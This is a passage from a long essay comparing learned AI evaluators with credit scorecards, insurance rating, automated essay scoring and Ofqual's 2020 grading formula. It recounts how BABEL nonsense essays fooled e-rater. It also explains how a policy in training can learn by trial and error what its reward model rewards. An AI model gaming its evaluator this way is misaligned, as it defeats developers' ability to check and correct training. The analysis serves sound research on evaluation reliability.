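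The CFPB also amended Regulation B twice in the spring of 2026. Its summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists no change to the scoring definition or the duty to give reasons, and the commentary in force since July 21 still explains both. One amendment eliminated "denial-reason data" from what lenders report to the government about small-business loans, but lenders must still give reasons to applicants.

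The other amendment removed the "effects test", which had allowed challenges to neutral lending practices that disproportionately excluded a protected group. Under the new commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they stand in for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favor or disadvantage people on that basis. A lender that uses a fact without intending to discriminate no longer has to defend its use under Regulation B, even if it mostly excludes one group.

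Some states are adding their own requirements. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show a refused customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct mistakes. That should help people catch a wrong income or a debt that isn't theirs, but it won't show them how much either one affected the decision.

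### The guidance on model risk

Banks also have regulators who care whether their models lose money. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on "model risk", the harm a bank can suffer from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, divides validation into three parts.

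- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the tests that the developers ran. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's output with what happened. The agencies consider this useful for testing the experts too, when a model depends heavily on their judgment.
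- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank keeps checking performance as its products, its customers and the market change, and adjusts or rebuilds a model that has deteriorated.

Banks usually validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent need can use the model before validation, but it should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, for example by restricting its use. The agencies also want "effective challenge" from reviewers who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed.

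Two warnings in SR 26-2 would also apply to AI laboratories. The first is that using a model beyond its original purpose adds uncertainty. A developer would face this if it trained a chatbot using a judge meant for ranking finished ones. The second is that models relying on the same data or assumptions can go wrong together, as could several reward models trained on the same labels. The agencies therefore advise assessing risk across models as well as for each model individually.

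The guidance is weaker than its wording suggests. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own). The agencies explain in a footnote that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They do not argue that validation or outcomes analysis would fail on these models, so the exclusion is not evidence that actuarial checks don't transfer. Banks are supposed to use their existing risk management to decide what controls to apply to them. Other kinds of AI remain in scope. A language-model judge generates text, so it is presumably excluded. A reward model is harder to classify, because developers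 usually build it from a generative model but it returns only a number.

A companion bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), repeats the exclusion and announces a coming request for information about banks' use of AI. It also rescinds the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models. In November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the federal government's new term for AI. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions. It suggests rating a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

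The OCC's framework keeps much of the older approach, including testing, monitoring and independent challenge among its sixteen components. But *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. A bank that let a language model decide on loans would have to give refused applicants its reasons under Regulation B, but neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework would require the bank to meet a validation standard.

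### How insurers justify a price

American states regulate insurance prices more directly than anyone regulates credit scores. For most insurance that ordinary people buy, such as car and home insurance, the insurer files its rates, the rules for applying them and supporting data with a state insurance department. Some states must approve a rate before the insurer can charge it, while others let the insurer charge it at once and may object later. The usual legal standard is that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The ban on inadequate rates protects customers from an insurer that charges too little to pay its claims, and the ban on unfair discrimination generally means that differences in price must reflect differences in expected cost.

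Legislators and voters sometimes go further and limit the weights. California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires car insurers to give the most weight to a driver's safety record, then to annual mileage, then to years of driving experience. An insurer must follow that order even if another fact predicts claims better.

Insurers often have to price groups for which they have few records. Suppose 50 policies covering one kind of delivery van cost $1,200 each in claims last year, while the average across all vans was $800. The difference might be real, or a few bad accidents might have caused it. Actuaries handle this with credibility weighting, which mixes the two figures:

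estimate = Z × (the class's own average) + (1 − Z) × (the overall average)

Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of policies in the class, and k is a constant that depends on how noisy claims are. With n = 50 and k = 150, Z is 50/200, or 0.25. The estimate is 0.25 × $1,200 + 0.75 × $800 = $900. If the insurer had 450 such policies with the same average, Z would be 0.75 and the estimate $1,100.

The formula comes from minimizing the expected squared error. Let v be the variance of a single policy's cost around its class's true average, and let a be the variance of the true averages from one class to another. The class's own record is an average of n policies, so chance gives it an error variance of v/n. The overall average misses the class's true cost by an amount with variance a. The expected squared error of the mixture is therefore

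Z² × v/n + (1 − Z)² × a

Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives Z = a / (a + v/n), which is n / (n + k) with k = v/a. For example, if individual costs have a variance of 6,000,000 (a standard deviation of about $2,450) and true class averages have a variance of 40,000 (a standard deviation of $200), k is 150. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann gave the method its modern form in 1967.

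Credibility weighting requires an insurer to measure how much evidence it has before deciding how far to trust it. Sample size also mattered in Dawes's work, where equal weights beat fitted ones on samples of about a hundred students. A standard reward model returns a single number for any response, with no indication of whether its training data held thousands of similar responses or none.

Underwriters, the employees who decide what to charge for insurance, still price many unusual or commercial risks case by case rather than with a filed formula. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test in which underwriters at one insurance company independently set premiums for the same customers from the same files. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. Executives expected a result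 of about 10%, but the median was 55%, equivalent to one underwriter charging $9,500 and another $16,700.

The audit is strong evidence of the inconsistency that makes formulas attractive. But it didn't use outcomes, so it can't show which premiums were right. A formula would have eliminated the difference even if it had charged every customer double the right premium.

### Where the precedent is weaker than it looks

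Lenders learn whether people repay only if they lend to them. The same problem spoiled the parole study, and it affects credit scoring every day. Suppose a loan officer receives 100 applications with identical scores and lends only to the 20 applicants who seem unusually careful with money. Eighteen of them repay. Fifty-six of the other 80 would have repaid, but nobody finds out. The lender's records show a repayment rate of 90% at that score, while the true rate for all 100 is 74%. A scorecard built on these records will overestimate how likely the next applicants with that score are to repay.

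Lenders try to correct for this with "reject inference", which assigns likely outcomes to the applicants they refused. The simplest version assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same recorded facts, which is false in the example. A lender could get evidence by approving a random sample of applicants below the cutoff, but it would have to pay for the defaults. The two checks that the CFPB suggests don't solve the problem either, because one tracks late payments by score range only on loans the lender made, and the other compares applicant populations without using repayment data.

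Learned evaluators have an advantage here. A developer can fill in the missing cases by paying someone to label any response, including one the evaluator scored badly, though the labels are still opinions.

Even with a complete set of outcomes, a lender would still have to choose which one to predict. Predicting missed payments would favor different applicants than predicting the profit on the account. The best-known example of what this kind of choice can lead to comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need.

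At the score that automatically put patients forward for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a low predicted cost could mean good health or poor access to care. The researchers trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

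This score would have passed an outcomes analysis that compared predicted costs with actual costs. The error was in the choice of target, which is a judgment about what the program is for, and no amount of cost data would have exposed it. Regulation B leaves much of that choice to the lender's business judgment. The people who write instructions for labelers make a similar choice when they decide whether "better" means more accurate, more pleasant to read or safer.

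Populations also change. To detect this, lenders often use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share when the lender built the scorecard:

index = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the shares in the low, middle and high bands move from 20%, 50% and 30% to 35%, 45% and 20%, the three terms are about 0.084, 0.005 and 0.041, and the index is 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 deserves a closer look, and a value above 0.25 needs a serious review.

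The index detects a change in who applies but not in how the same people behave, such as when borrowers with steady jobs and old addresses start missing payments in a recession. That change shows up only in repayment records, which build up so slowly that a scorecard can be wrong for a long time before anyone can prove it. When a developer trains a policy against a reward model, the problem develops faster because the policy's responses change with every round of training, but new labels can arrive within days.

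Many credit models are no longer scorecards. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a note by another law firm, says that black-box models are widely used in lending and that lenders and developers may not fully understand their results. Facts about an applicant can interact in such a model, and when they do, each fact no longer has a fixed number of points.

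Lenders can still produce reasons by other means. One common method, Shapley values, adds an applicant's facts to the model one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each fact changes the score. Suppose a typical applicant scores 60. A short job history or a high card balance alone lowers the score to 58, and the two together lower it to 40. Each fact lowers the score by 2 points if it is added first and by 18 if it is added second, so each gets a Shapley value of −10. The refusal letter would list both facts, but the applicant would not learn that fixing either one would recover 18 of the 20 points.

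## Machine grading of examinations

An essay-scoring engine is the older technology most like a learned evaluator because, unlike a credit scorecard, it takes open text and predicts the mark a human reader would give. Testing organizations have worked on such engines since the 1960s, and critics have long tried to fool the software.

### How an engine turns an essay into a mark

Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-grading engine, Project Essay Grade, separated the qualities a marker cares about from the features a computer can count. In 1966 he called an intrinsic quality a "trin" and a feature that approximates it a "prox". For example, good word choice is a trin, and the share of words missing from a list of common words is a prox for it, because students with good diction tend to use rarer words. Les Perelman of MIT, a leading critic of the method, writes in *The BABEL Generator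 and E-Rater* (2020) that most later engines still add up weighted proxies.

The best-known successor is e-rater. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, has used it since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with a small set of features that people can understand. It measures vocabulary by the rarity and average length of the words. According to Perelman, it measures organization and development by the number and length of the essay's sections, which are roughly its paragraphs. Other features cover grammar, spelling and style.

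The developers then run a regression to find the weights that best reproduce human marks. With made-up weights, the result might be

predicted mark = 0.2 + 0.004 × words + 0.5 × average letters per word − 0.2 × errors per 100 words

An essay of 400 words, averaging 4.6 letters a word and two errors per 100 words, has a predicted score of 0.2 + 1.6 + 2.3 − 0.4 = 3.7, which rounds to 4 on the GRE's six-point scale. Adding 300 words of padding with the same average word length and error rate would raise the prediction to 4.9, which rounds to 5.

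Like Goldberg's models of his psychologists, an essay-scoring engine is consistent but inherits the mistakes its human graders share. Goldberg's models, however, used the same facts as the psychologists, whereas the engine has only proxies for the argument that a human reader can follow.

Those proxies can be enough to match readers closely. In a study that ETS summarizes, researchers compared a general version of e-rater, which ignored the topic, with versions fitted to each question. The fitted versions could also compare an essay's vocabulary with that of high-scoring and low-scoring essays on the same question. On GRE essays that argue for a position, the general version's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a reader's marks, compared with 0.74 for a second reader's marks. Adding the vocabulary comparison raised e-rater's correlation only to 0.80. On essays that criticize someone else's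 argument, the correlations were 0.76 for the general version and 0.79 for the second reader.

The researchers concluded that the readers had not given content much weight, though two measures of vocabulary may simply be a poor way to detect good content. Either way, an engine that didn't take the topic into account agreed with a reader about as well as another reader did, so agreement with people can't show that an evaluator has responded to what a text means.

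ETS also compared the marks with other measures of the students, such as college grades and other GRE scores, which is the closest this field gets to checking outcomes. E-rater's scores generally tracked these measures better than readers' marks did. An earlier study found the opposite, though the relationships were weak for both, so it's hard to say which is the better guide to a student's ability.

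### Essays written to fool the engine

For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS asked writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts for essays that its scoring engine, e-rater, would mark too high or too low. Human readers marked the same essays. They came within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater came within one point of them only 65% of the time, according to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a statement opposing machine scoring by NCTE, an association of English teachers.

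E-rater scored essays too high more often than too low. Some essays that received a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from human readers just repeated whole paragraphs. Others borrowed key phrases from the question and agreed with it instead of analyzing it. E-rater scored essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions too low. People wrote these essays to make e-rater fail, so the 65% does not indicate its accuracy on ordinary essays. But testing only on ordinary essays would not have shown a developer how far that accuracy could drop.

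ETS responded with filters. In a chapter also called *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that later versions of e-rater send repetitive essays straight to human raters. Other filters screen for off-topic essays. In ETS's tests, a set of filters caught at least 93% of the GRE essays that readers had given a zero, while flagging only about 1% to 3% of all essays.

A filter works on tricks that somebody has already thought of. In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates met weekly for four weeks and wrote BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into pages of nonsense full of long, rare words. They based it largely on Attali and Burstein's description of e-rater, so publishing e-rater's features had made it easier to attack as well as to understand. Perelman then paid to submit 19 pairs of BABEL essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE.

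All 38 essays scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. One of those 16 contains the claim that "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction". Fourteen of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman made the longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter ones.

ETS researchers later built a filter for BABEL essays. Perelman considers the filter irrelevant because no student can run BABEL in an examination room. Students can still memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs, which a filter trained on BABEL would almost certainly miss. He also notes that the newer e-rater still gave a 5 to about three-quarters of one set of 20,000 BABEL essays, even though it could now flag them.

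There is some evidence that coaching already works on e-rater. ETS found that it scored one type of GRE essay from test takers in China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggested that students at coaching schools might be memorizing long passages. E-rater would give credit for a passage's grammar and structure, while a reader might notice that it doesn't quite fit the question.

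The engine also marked African American test takers' essays up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human readers did. Perelman thinks uneven error detection contributes to both gaps. E-rater catches nonstandard verb forms fairly reliably but misses many errors with "a" and "the", and he suggests that missing these errors helps Mandarin speakers.

Because of these differences, ETS chose to use e-rater only as a check on the human reader. If e-rater's score is within half a point of the reader's mark, the reader's mark stands. Otherwise a second reader marks the essay and ETS averages the two human marks. ETS expected 41% of one type of essay and 47% of the other to still need a second reader. Under this design, an essay that fools e-rater but not the first reader goes to another person, so fooling e-rater does not raise its mark.

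### The Texas record

In December 2023, Texas began using a scoring engine to grade written answers on STAAR, its school tests. The engine's mark stands for most answers. According to *STAAR and AI*, a guide from the regional education service ESC Region 13, more than 21 other states have used scoring engines.

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how the agency scores written answers with an automated engine. Educators first agree on marks for sample answers to each question. Trained scorers then mark answers from a trial run, and the developers fit the engine to those marks. The agency requires the engine's marks on new answers to match the scorers' marks as often as the scorers' marks match one another. Once testing starts, the engine scores every answer in English, and people also score at least a quarter of them. When both score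 an answer, the person's score counts.

In spring 2024 the engine scored 9.69 million answers on the reading tests, and people also scored 28.2% of them, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The agency chose about a tenth of those at random. It sent most of the others to people because the engine had low confidence that its score would match a human one, and the rest because they were unusual, for example because they contained words that weren't in the training answers. The engine automatically gave zero to essays of eight words or fewer and to essays copied mostly from the test, and no person scored them.

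The random sample gives the state a fair check on the engine. On short answers, the engine matched the final human score 87.1% of the time, while two human scorers matched each other 84.8% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the engine because experts settled some of the scorers' disagreements before the agency set the final score. A few days after testing ended, the developers refitted the engine to a sample of that year's answers and rescored everything.

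Schools have nevertheless challenged far more scores each year. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports the number of requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests.

| Spring | Requests |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 |
| 2025 | 21,620 |
| 2026 | 64,489 |

After people reviewed scores in 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 of them, twice as many as the year before. The engine had originally given 58% of these scores and people the other 42%. If the work was divided about as it was in 2024, when the engine alone scored 72% of all answers, then the state raised human scores almost twice as often per answer as the engine's.

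That doesn't show that people are worse at scoring, because the engine passes its difficult cases to them. Many of these are on the border between two scores, where a second opinion is most likely to differ. The schools also chose which answers to challenge. The engine's scores accounted for 58% of the successful challenges, but the success rates depend on their share of all challenges. If that share were 80%, about 15% of challenges to the engine's scores would have succeeded, compared with 43% of challenges to human scores. If it were 50%, the rates would be 24% and 17%, and the engine would look worse.

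The total can't give an error rate for the whole test either. About one request in five succeeded, if each request covered a single score. But a school pays a fee only when the score stays the same, so it has a reason to challenge scores it expects to change. Menchaca also reports that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all written answers, but that figure leaves out any mistakes nobody challenged. The growth in requests may reflect publicity more than accuracy. Allison Matney, who directs a center on school accountability, attributes it to superintendents hearing about the engine and the review process from one another and from the press.

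*STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, from the teachers' union Texas AFT, reports that roughly 80% of written answers on one English test got zero in the first round scored by an automated engine. About a quarter got zero the previous spring, when people did all the scoring. State officials replied that many students who take the test in the fall are retaking it after falling short. Both the scorer and the students had changed, so the two figures alone can't show which caused the rise in zeros.

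Texas also corrected scores in 2026 without help from the schools. Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that about 27,200 students gained credit in an annual review of very short typed answers, such as a word or a number. The engine had graded none of these answers. More students may have gained from this review than from all the challenges to longer answers, although the figure for challenges counts scores rather than students.

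The agency says scoring every essay by hand would require four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Its officials also stress that the engine, unlike ChatGPT, doesn't learn from one answer to the next.

### Language models as markers

No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, has used language models as judges since 2025. Its judges, human or AI, read two pieces of writing and choose the better one, much as the labelers for a reward model do. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), written by the company's director of education and its chief executive, reports that two people choose the same piece about 85% of the time. An AI judge and a person agree 82% to 83% of the time.

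There is other evidence that the AI judgments are meaningful. The company split some schools between AI and human judges, and pupils' results in one session predicted their results in the next about equally well under both. The AI judges' scores for Australian pupils also rose quickly in the early years and more slowly later, as children's writing is known to improve. When people and AI disagreed badly, it was usually because a person had pressed the wrong button or been put off by poor handwriting.

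The data come from the company that sells the service. Its claim that nobody can systematically game the AI judges is its weakest, because it relies on Christodoulou's failure to think of a way. ETS had asked outside experts to try to game its own system, and they succeeded.

OpRaise, a study led by the University of Cambridge and described by the journalist 张 (2026) in *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗*, had less encouraging results. Researchers gave 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They varied the instructions, and supplied full marking criteria and the expected spread of marks. Depending on the setup, the models matched the human degree class for 35% to 65% of essays. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had a wider vocabulary or used more complex sentences, as e-rater did. When the researchers resubmitted an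 essay, the mark hardly changed, so averaging repeated marks would not fix the problem.

The models also pulled marks toward the middle. They took a few points off essays that people had marked at 75 and added a few to essays that people had marked at 50. Part of this would happen even if a second lecturer marked the essays. If two lecturers' marks average 62, are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.7, essays that the first marks at 75 will get 62 + 0.7 × 13, or about 71, on average from the second, because the first lecturer was generous to some of them. Essays marked at 50 will get about 54. The models' marks should therefore be compared with a second human mark across the whole range. A 50% match with the degree class could likewise be poor or quite normal, depending on how often two lecturers match.

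Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers a paper that found AI tools typically too generous. The paper is probably the Cardiff and Melbourne study in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays, which IT之家's *卡迪夫大学新研究：AI尚无法像人类教师一样可靠地批改作业* (2026) had reported two days earlier. Generosity is fairly easy to correct. For some versions of e-rater, ETS shifted the scores until their average matched the human readers' average. But a shift leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't help if the model has ranked the wrong essays highest.

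### England's grades in 2020

A grading formula can fail without reading any essays. In 2020 the government canceled England's school examinations because of the pandemic, and the examinations regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades anyway. Schools sent in a predicted grade for each student and ranked their students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual used the ranking but not the predicted grades, and calculated how many of each grade the school could have:

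share of students with a grade = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. Ofqual used national patterns and students' earlier examination results to calculate q, the share to expect this year, and p, the share to expect from the school's previous students. The last term, r, is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

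Suppose that 10% of a school's students used to get an A or better in history, that q is 16% and p is 12%, and that r is 0.8. The formula then allows 10 + 0.8 × (16 − 12) = 13.2% of students to get an A or better, which is about four in a class of 30. The student ranked fifth gets a B at best, however good their work is. In insurance terms, this is credibility weighting with almost no weight on the individual.

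On August 13, Ofqual released the results for A-levels, the examinations that decide university places. The formula had lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers predicted. Ofqual published the method the same day in a report of more than 300 pages, so anyone could see how it worked. Students protested, and four days later the government let them keep the grades their teachers had predicted unless the formula had given them a higher grade.

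The formula had done what Ofqual wanted at the national level. It gave 27.6% of entries an A or better, compared with 25.2% in 2019, while the teachers' predictions would have given about 38%. But students wanted to be graded on their own work, and the formula relied mostly on other people's. Small classes were an exception because Ofqual relied wholly or partly on teachers' predictions for them, which helped private schools, since they have more small classes. People could find these problems because Ofqual published the formula, but publishing it didn't fix them. Ofqual also couldn't compare the grades with what the students would have earned, because the examinations never took place.

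### Appeals, second readers and the speed of adaptation

Ofqual at first restricted appeals to narrow grounds, such as errors in a school's data, and left schools to file them. Examination systems usually offer more protection. A Texas family that doubts a score can ask for a person to review it. According to ETS, tests that decide admissions or professional licenses typically use more than one human rater and resolve disagreements between them, because human scoring has known limitations. Officials can also be held responsible, as when Ofqual's chief regulator resigned within two weeks of the results.

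Training a model against a learned evaluator usually involves none of this. If the evaluator gives a good response a low score, nobody complains, and the training algorithm makes similar responses less likely. A developer could copy Texas by sending people a random tenth of the responses, along with those the evaluator is least sure about. It could also copy ETS by letting a person's mark overrule the machine's. But someone would have to decide whose judgment is final, as the Texas agency does when it approves the sample answers.

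Even with these protections, a policy would adapt to its evaluator much faster than students do. A student who wants to exploit an engine has to learn the tricks, practice them for months and then pay to take the test, perhaps once or twice. Each test returns a single score, with no indication of which sentences raised it. The policy in Liu and colleagues' study got several scores for every prompt, over hundreds of rounds. A policy can discover what its evaluator rewards by trial and error, whereas Perelman and the undergraduates needed a published description of e-rater.

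## How closely learned evaluators agree with human raters

Before training a policy against a learned evaluator, developers usually check how often the evaluator's verdicts match people's. If a reward model gives the higher score to the response labelers preferred in 75% of new pairs, the developer reports 75% accuracy. A lender instead measures a scorecard's accuracy by whether borrowers repaid.

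### Labels and outcomes

Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in their 1989 article that an automatic procedure isn't necessarily actuarial, because a computer can also automate clinical judgment. Their example is a program that prints "dependency traits" whenever a certain response appears on a psychological test, as a clinician would. The program meets their first condition for an actuarial method because it needs no further human judgment. It meets the second only if someone has established that people who give that response are unusually dependent.

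Most reward models also fall short of the actuarial definition. They can look actuarial because they are automatic and developers fit them to thousands of cases, but those cases record which response a labeler preferred, not what happened to the people who relied on it. Reward models resemble Goldberg's models of his psychologists, which outperformed the psychologists by being more consistent but kept their wrong weights. A prompted judge is even further from the definition, since its developer may have written the instructions without fitting anything to a record.

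For some tasks, though, the rating is the outcome to predict. If a company wants its chatbot's apologies to sound sincere, no later event will show that the customers who found them sincere were wrong. A reward model trained on some customers' ratings to predict other customers' ratings would be fully actuarial, with the second group's ratings as the outcomes. The same goes for humor and taste in fiction.

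This defense requires the raters to be the people whose reactions matter, and a contractor paid to compare two apologies may not react as an angry customer would. It also doesn't extend to advice about a burn, where the raters can be mistaken. Few reward models judge only matters of taste or only matters of fact. Gehrmann notes that a reward model for training has to score many tasks and kinds of output, while the metrics researchers use to monitor systems tend to be narrower. The same score may therefore reflect taste for one response and factual accuracy for the next.

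### Judges that agree with one another more than with people

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared several kinds of judge with human ratings in September and October 2026. They drew 5,003 cases from seven public benchmarks and sorted them into nine panels. In each case, the judge assessed how well one text met one criterion. Two panels used yes-or-no criteria to assess students' chemistry answers and chatbots' replies about health. The other seven mostly used rating scales.

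Three of the judges were language models from their companies' fast, cheap tiers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. All five judges read the same criteria. Decision models write no reasoning before they answer, so they might make different mistakes from language models.

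The table shows how well Jev and the three language models agreed with one another and with the human labels on the rating-scale panels. The measure is a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It penalizes a two-level disagreement four times as heavily as a one-level disagreement. For panels with several human raters, the last column compares a single rater with the average of the others.

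| What the judges rated | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns in chatbot dialogues | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistants' replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to general questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue replies, Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
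| Dialogue replies, PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On every panel, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. On four of the six panels with several raters, they agreed with the labels better than one rater agreed with the others. On those four, they would have met the standard that the Texas agency sets for its scoring engine. Measured by exact matches, however, every judge fell short of a human rater on three of the six.

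High agreement among judges doesn't prove that they share errors. If the human labels are noisy, four accurate judges will agree with one another more than with the labels. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven rating-scale panels, 84 in all, and checked how the three language models had answered. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

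If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have matched. This baseline is high because it accounts for each model's tendencies. It is the rate at which the model gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label, so a general tendency to rate low can't explain the difference. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. Giving the language models more time to reason, or using each company's more expensive model, didn't change the conclusion.

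Some of these "errors" may be defensible. Jev made 72 of its most confident errors on the six panels with several raters, and the raters had disagreed in 62 of those cases. The label on these panels is a rounded average of the ratings, so a judge can be marked wrong for giving the same rating as one of the raters. The raters were unanimous in the other ten cases, which are too few to support a firm conclusion on their own. But the pattern also held across all of Jev's errors. On six of the seven panels, the share of errors that the language models repeated was 19 to 34 points above the baseline.

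The results were most disappointing on HelpSteer2, a public collection of ratings of assistants' replies. A constant guess, which ignores the reply, matched 60.0% of the labels exactly, while Jev and the three language models matched between 39.2% and 54.6%. The Decider matched 63.1% when it chose among named options, but its training data included HelpSteer2 ratings. It matched only 55.3% when it placed the same replies on a scale.

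The constant guess is still useless as an evaluator, because it gives every reply the same rating and so has a kappa of zero. The judges did separate better replies from worse ones to some extent, but a judge that spreads its ratings out gets fewer exact matches when most human ratings fall on the same level. An accuracy of 50% means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing.

The labels may also measure something other than their stated criterion. In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness correlate at 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness. Correct replies tend to be more helpful, but with a correlation this high, many raters may have been recording the same general impression twice. On the panel of long answers, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched 68.1% of the labels. No judge was clearly more or less accurate than that rule.

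### When a second judge helps, and what the raters may have known

In a cascade, a cheap judge handles every case and passes the ones it is least sure about to a more expensive judge. Texas does much the same when it sends its engine's low-confidence answers to people. Rao and Callison-Burch had good reason to try a cascade, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, and both decision models' confidence tracked their accuracy on most panels.

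The cascades saved money, often more than half the cost of the best language model. But with cheap language models as the second judge, they gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the labels to choose the confidence threshold. With more expensive second judges, the cascades gained at most 1.7 points over the best judge from either price tier. Pooling the judges' verdicts did no better than using the most accurate judge alone.

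A cascade can be more accurate than its expensive judge only on cases where the cheap judge is confident and right and the expensive one is wrong. With Jev as the cheap judge, the best cascade on each rating-scale panel had at most 14 such cases. The Texas system has a better second judge for this purpose, because a person's mistakes are less likely to match the engine's. But if people scored only the doubtful answers, the engine's confident mistakes would remain. Texas can find those only because people also score a random tenth of the answers.

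The judges and people may disagree partly because only the people knew certain rating conventions. The human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges on the rating-scale panels had criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had rewritten. On six of those seven panels, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. The gap was widest for the learners' essays, where people gave 36.3% of their ratings at the top two levels, while Jev and the language models each gave at most 4.2% of theirs at those levels.

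The top level of the grammar scale describes native-like writing. Someone used to reading learners' essays might award it to an excellent learner, but a judge that takes the description literally would rarely award it. If that is what happened, the judges applied the written criteria correctly, but the criteria were incomplete. Examination boards avoid this problem by training their scorers on sample answers.

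Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory. They inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and did not test them. The account also fits the Decider poorly, since the Decider matched 51.0% of the essay labels and a human rater matched 51.4%. They suggest rerunning the test with sample essays for each level, or giving the rewritten criteria to untrained people. If untrained readers were as harsh as the judges, missing conventions would be the most likely cause. If they were not, something the models share, such as similar training data, would become a more plausible cause.

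### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging, which made the ratings of Goldberg's psychologists more accurate, reduces errors that differ from one rater to the next, but not errors that all raters share. If a long response deserves 5 out of 10 and three people rate it 3, 5 and 7, their average is exactly right. If three judges make the same individual errors but also overrate long responses by 2 points, they rate it 5, 7 and 9, which averages 7. Adding a hundred more judges with the same bias would leave the average near 7.

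The two sets of ratings are equally spread out, so comparing the judges with one another would not reveal the extra 2 points. Judges can also agree closely with one another and still often differ from human raters. Gehrmann asked language models whether the source article supported a summary, and they matched the human verdict on 70% to 74% of summaries. Two of them, both reasoning models, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. If two models each matched the human verdict 72% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on only about 60% of summaries (0.72² + 0.28²).

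A formula from survey statistics turns the correlation between errors into an effective number of judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

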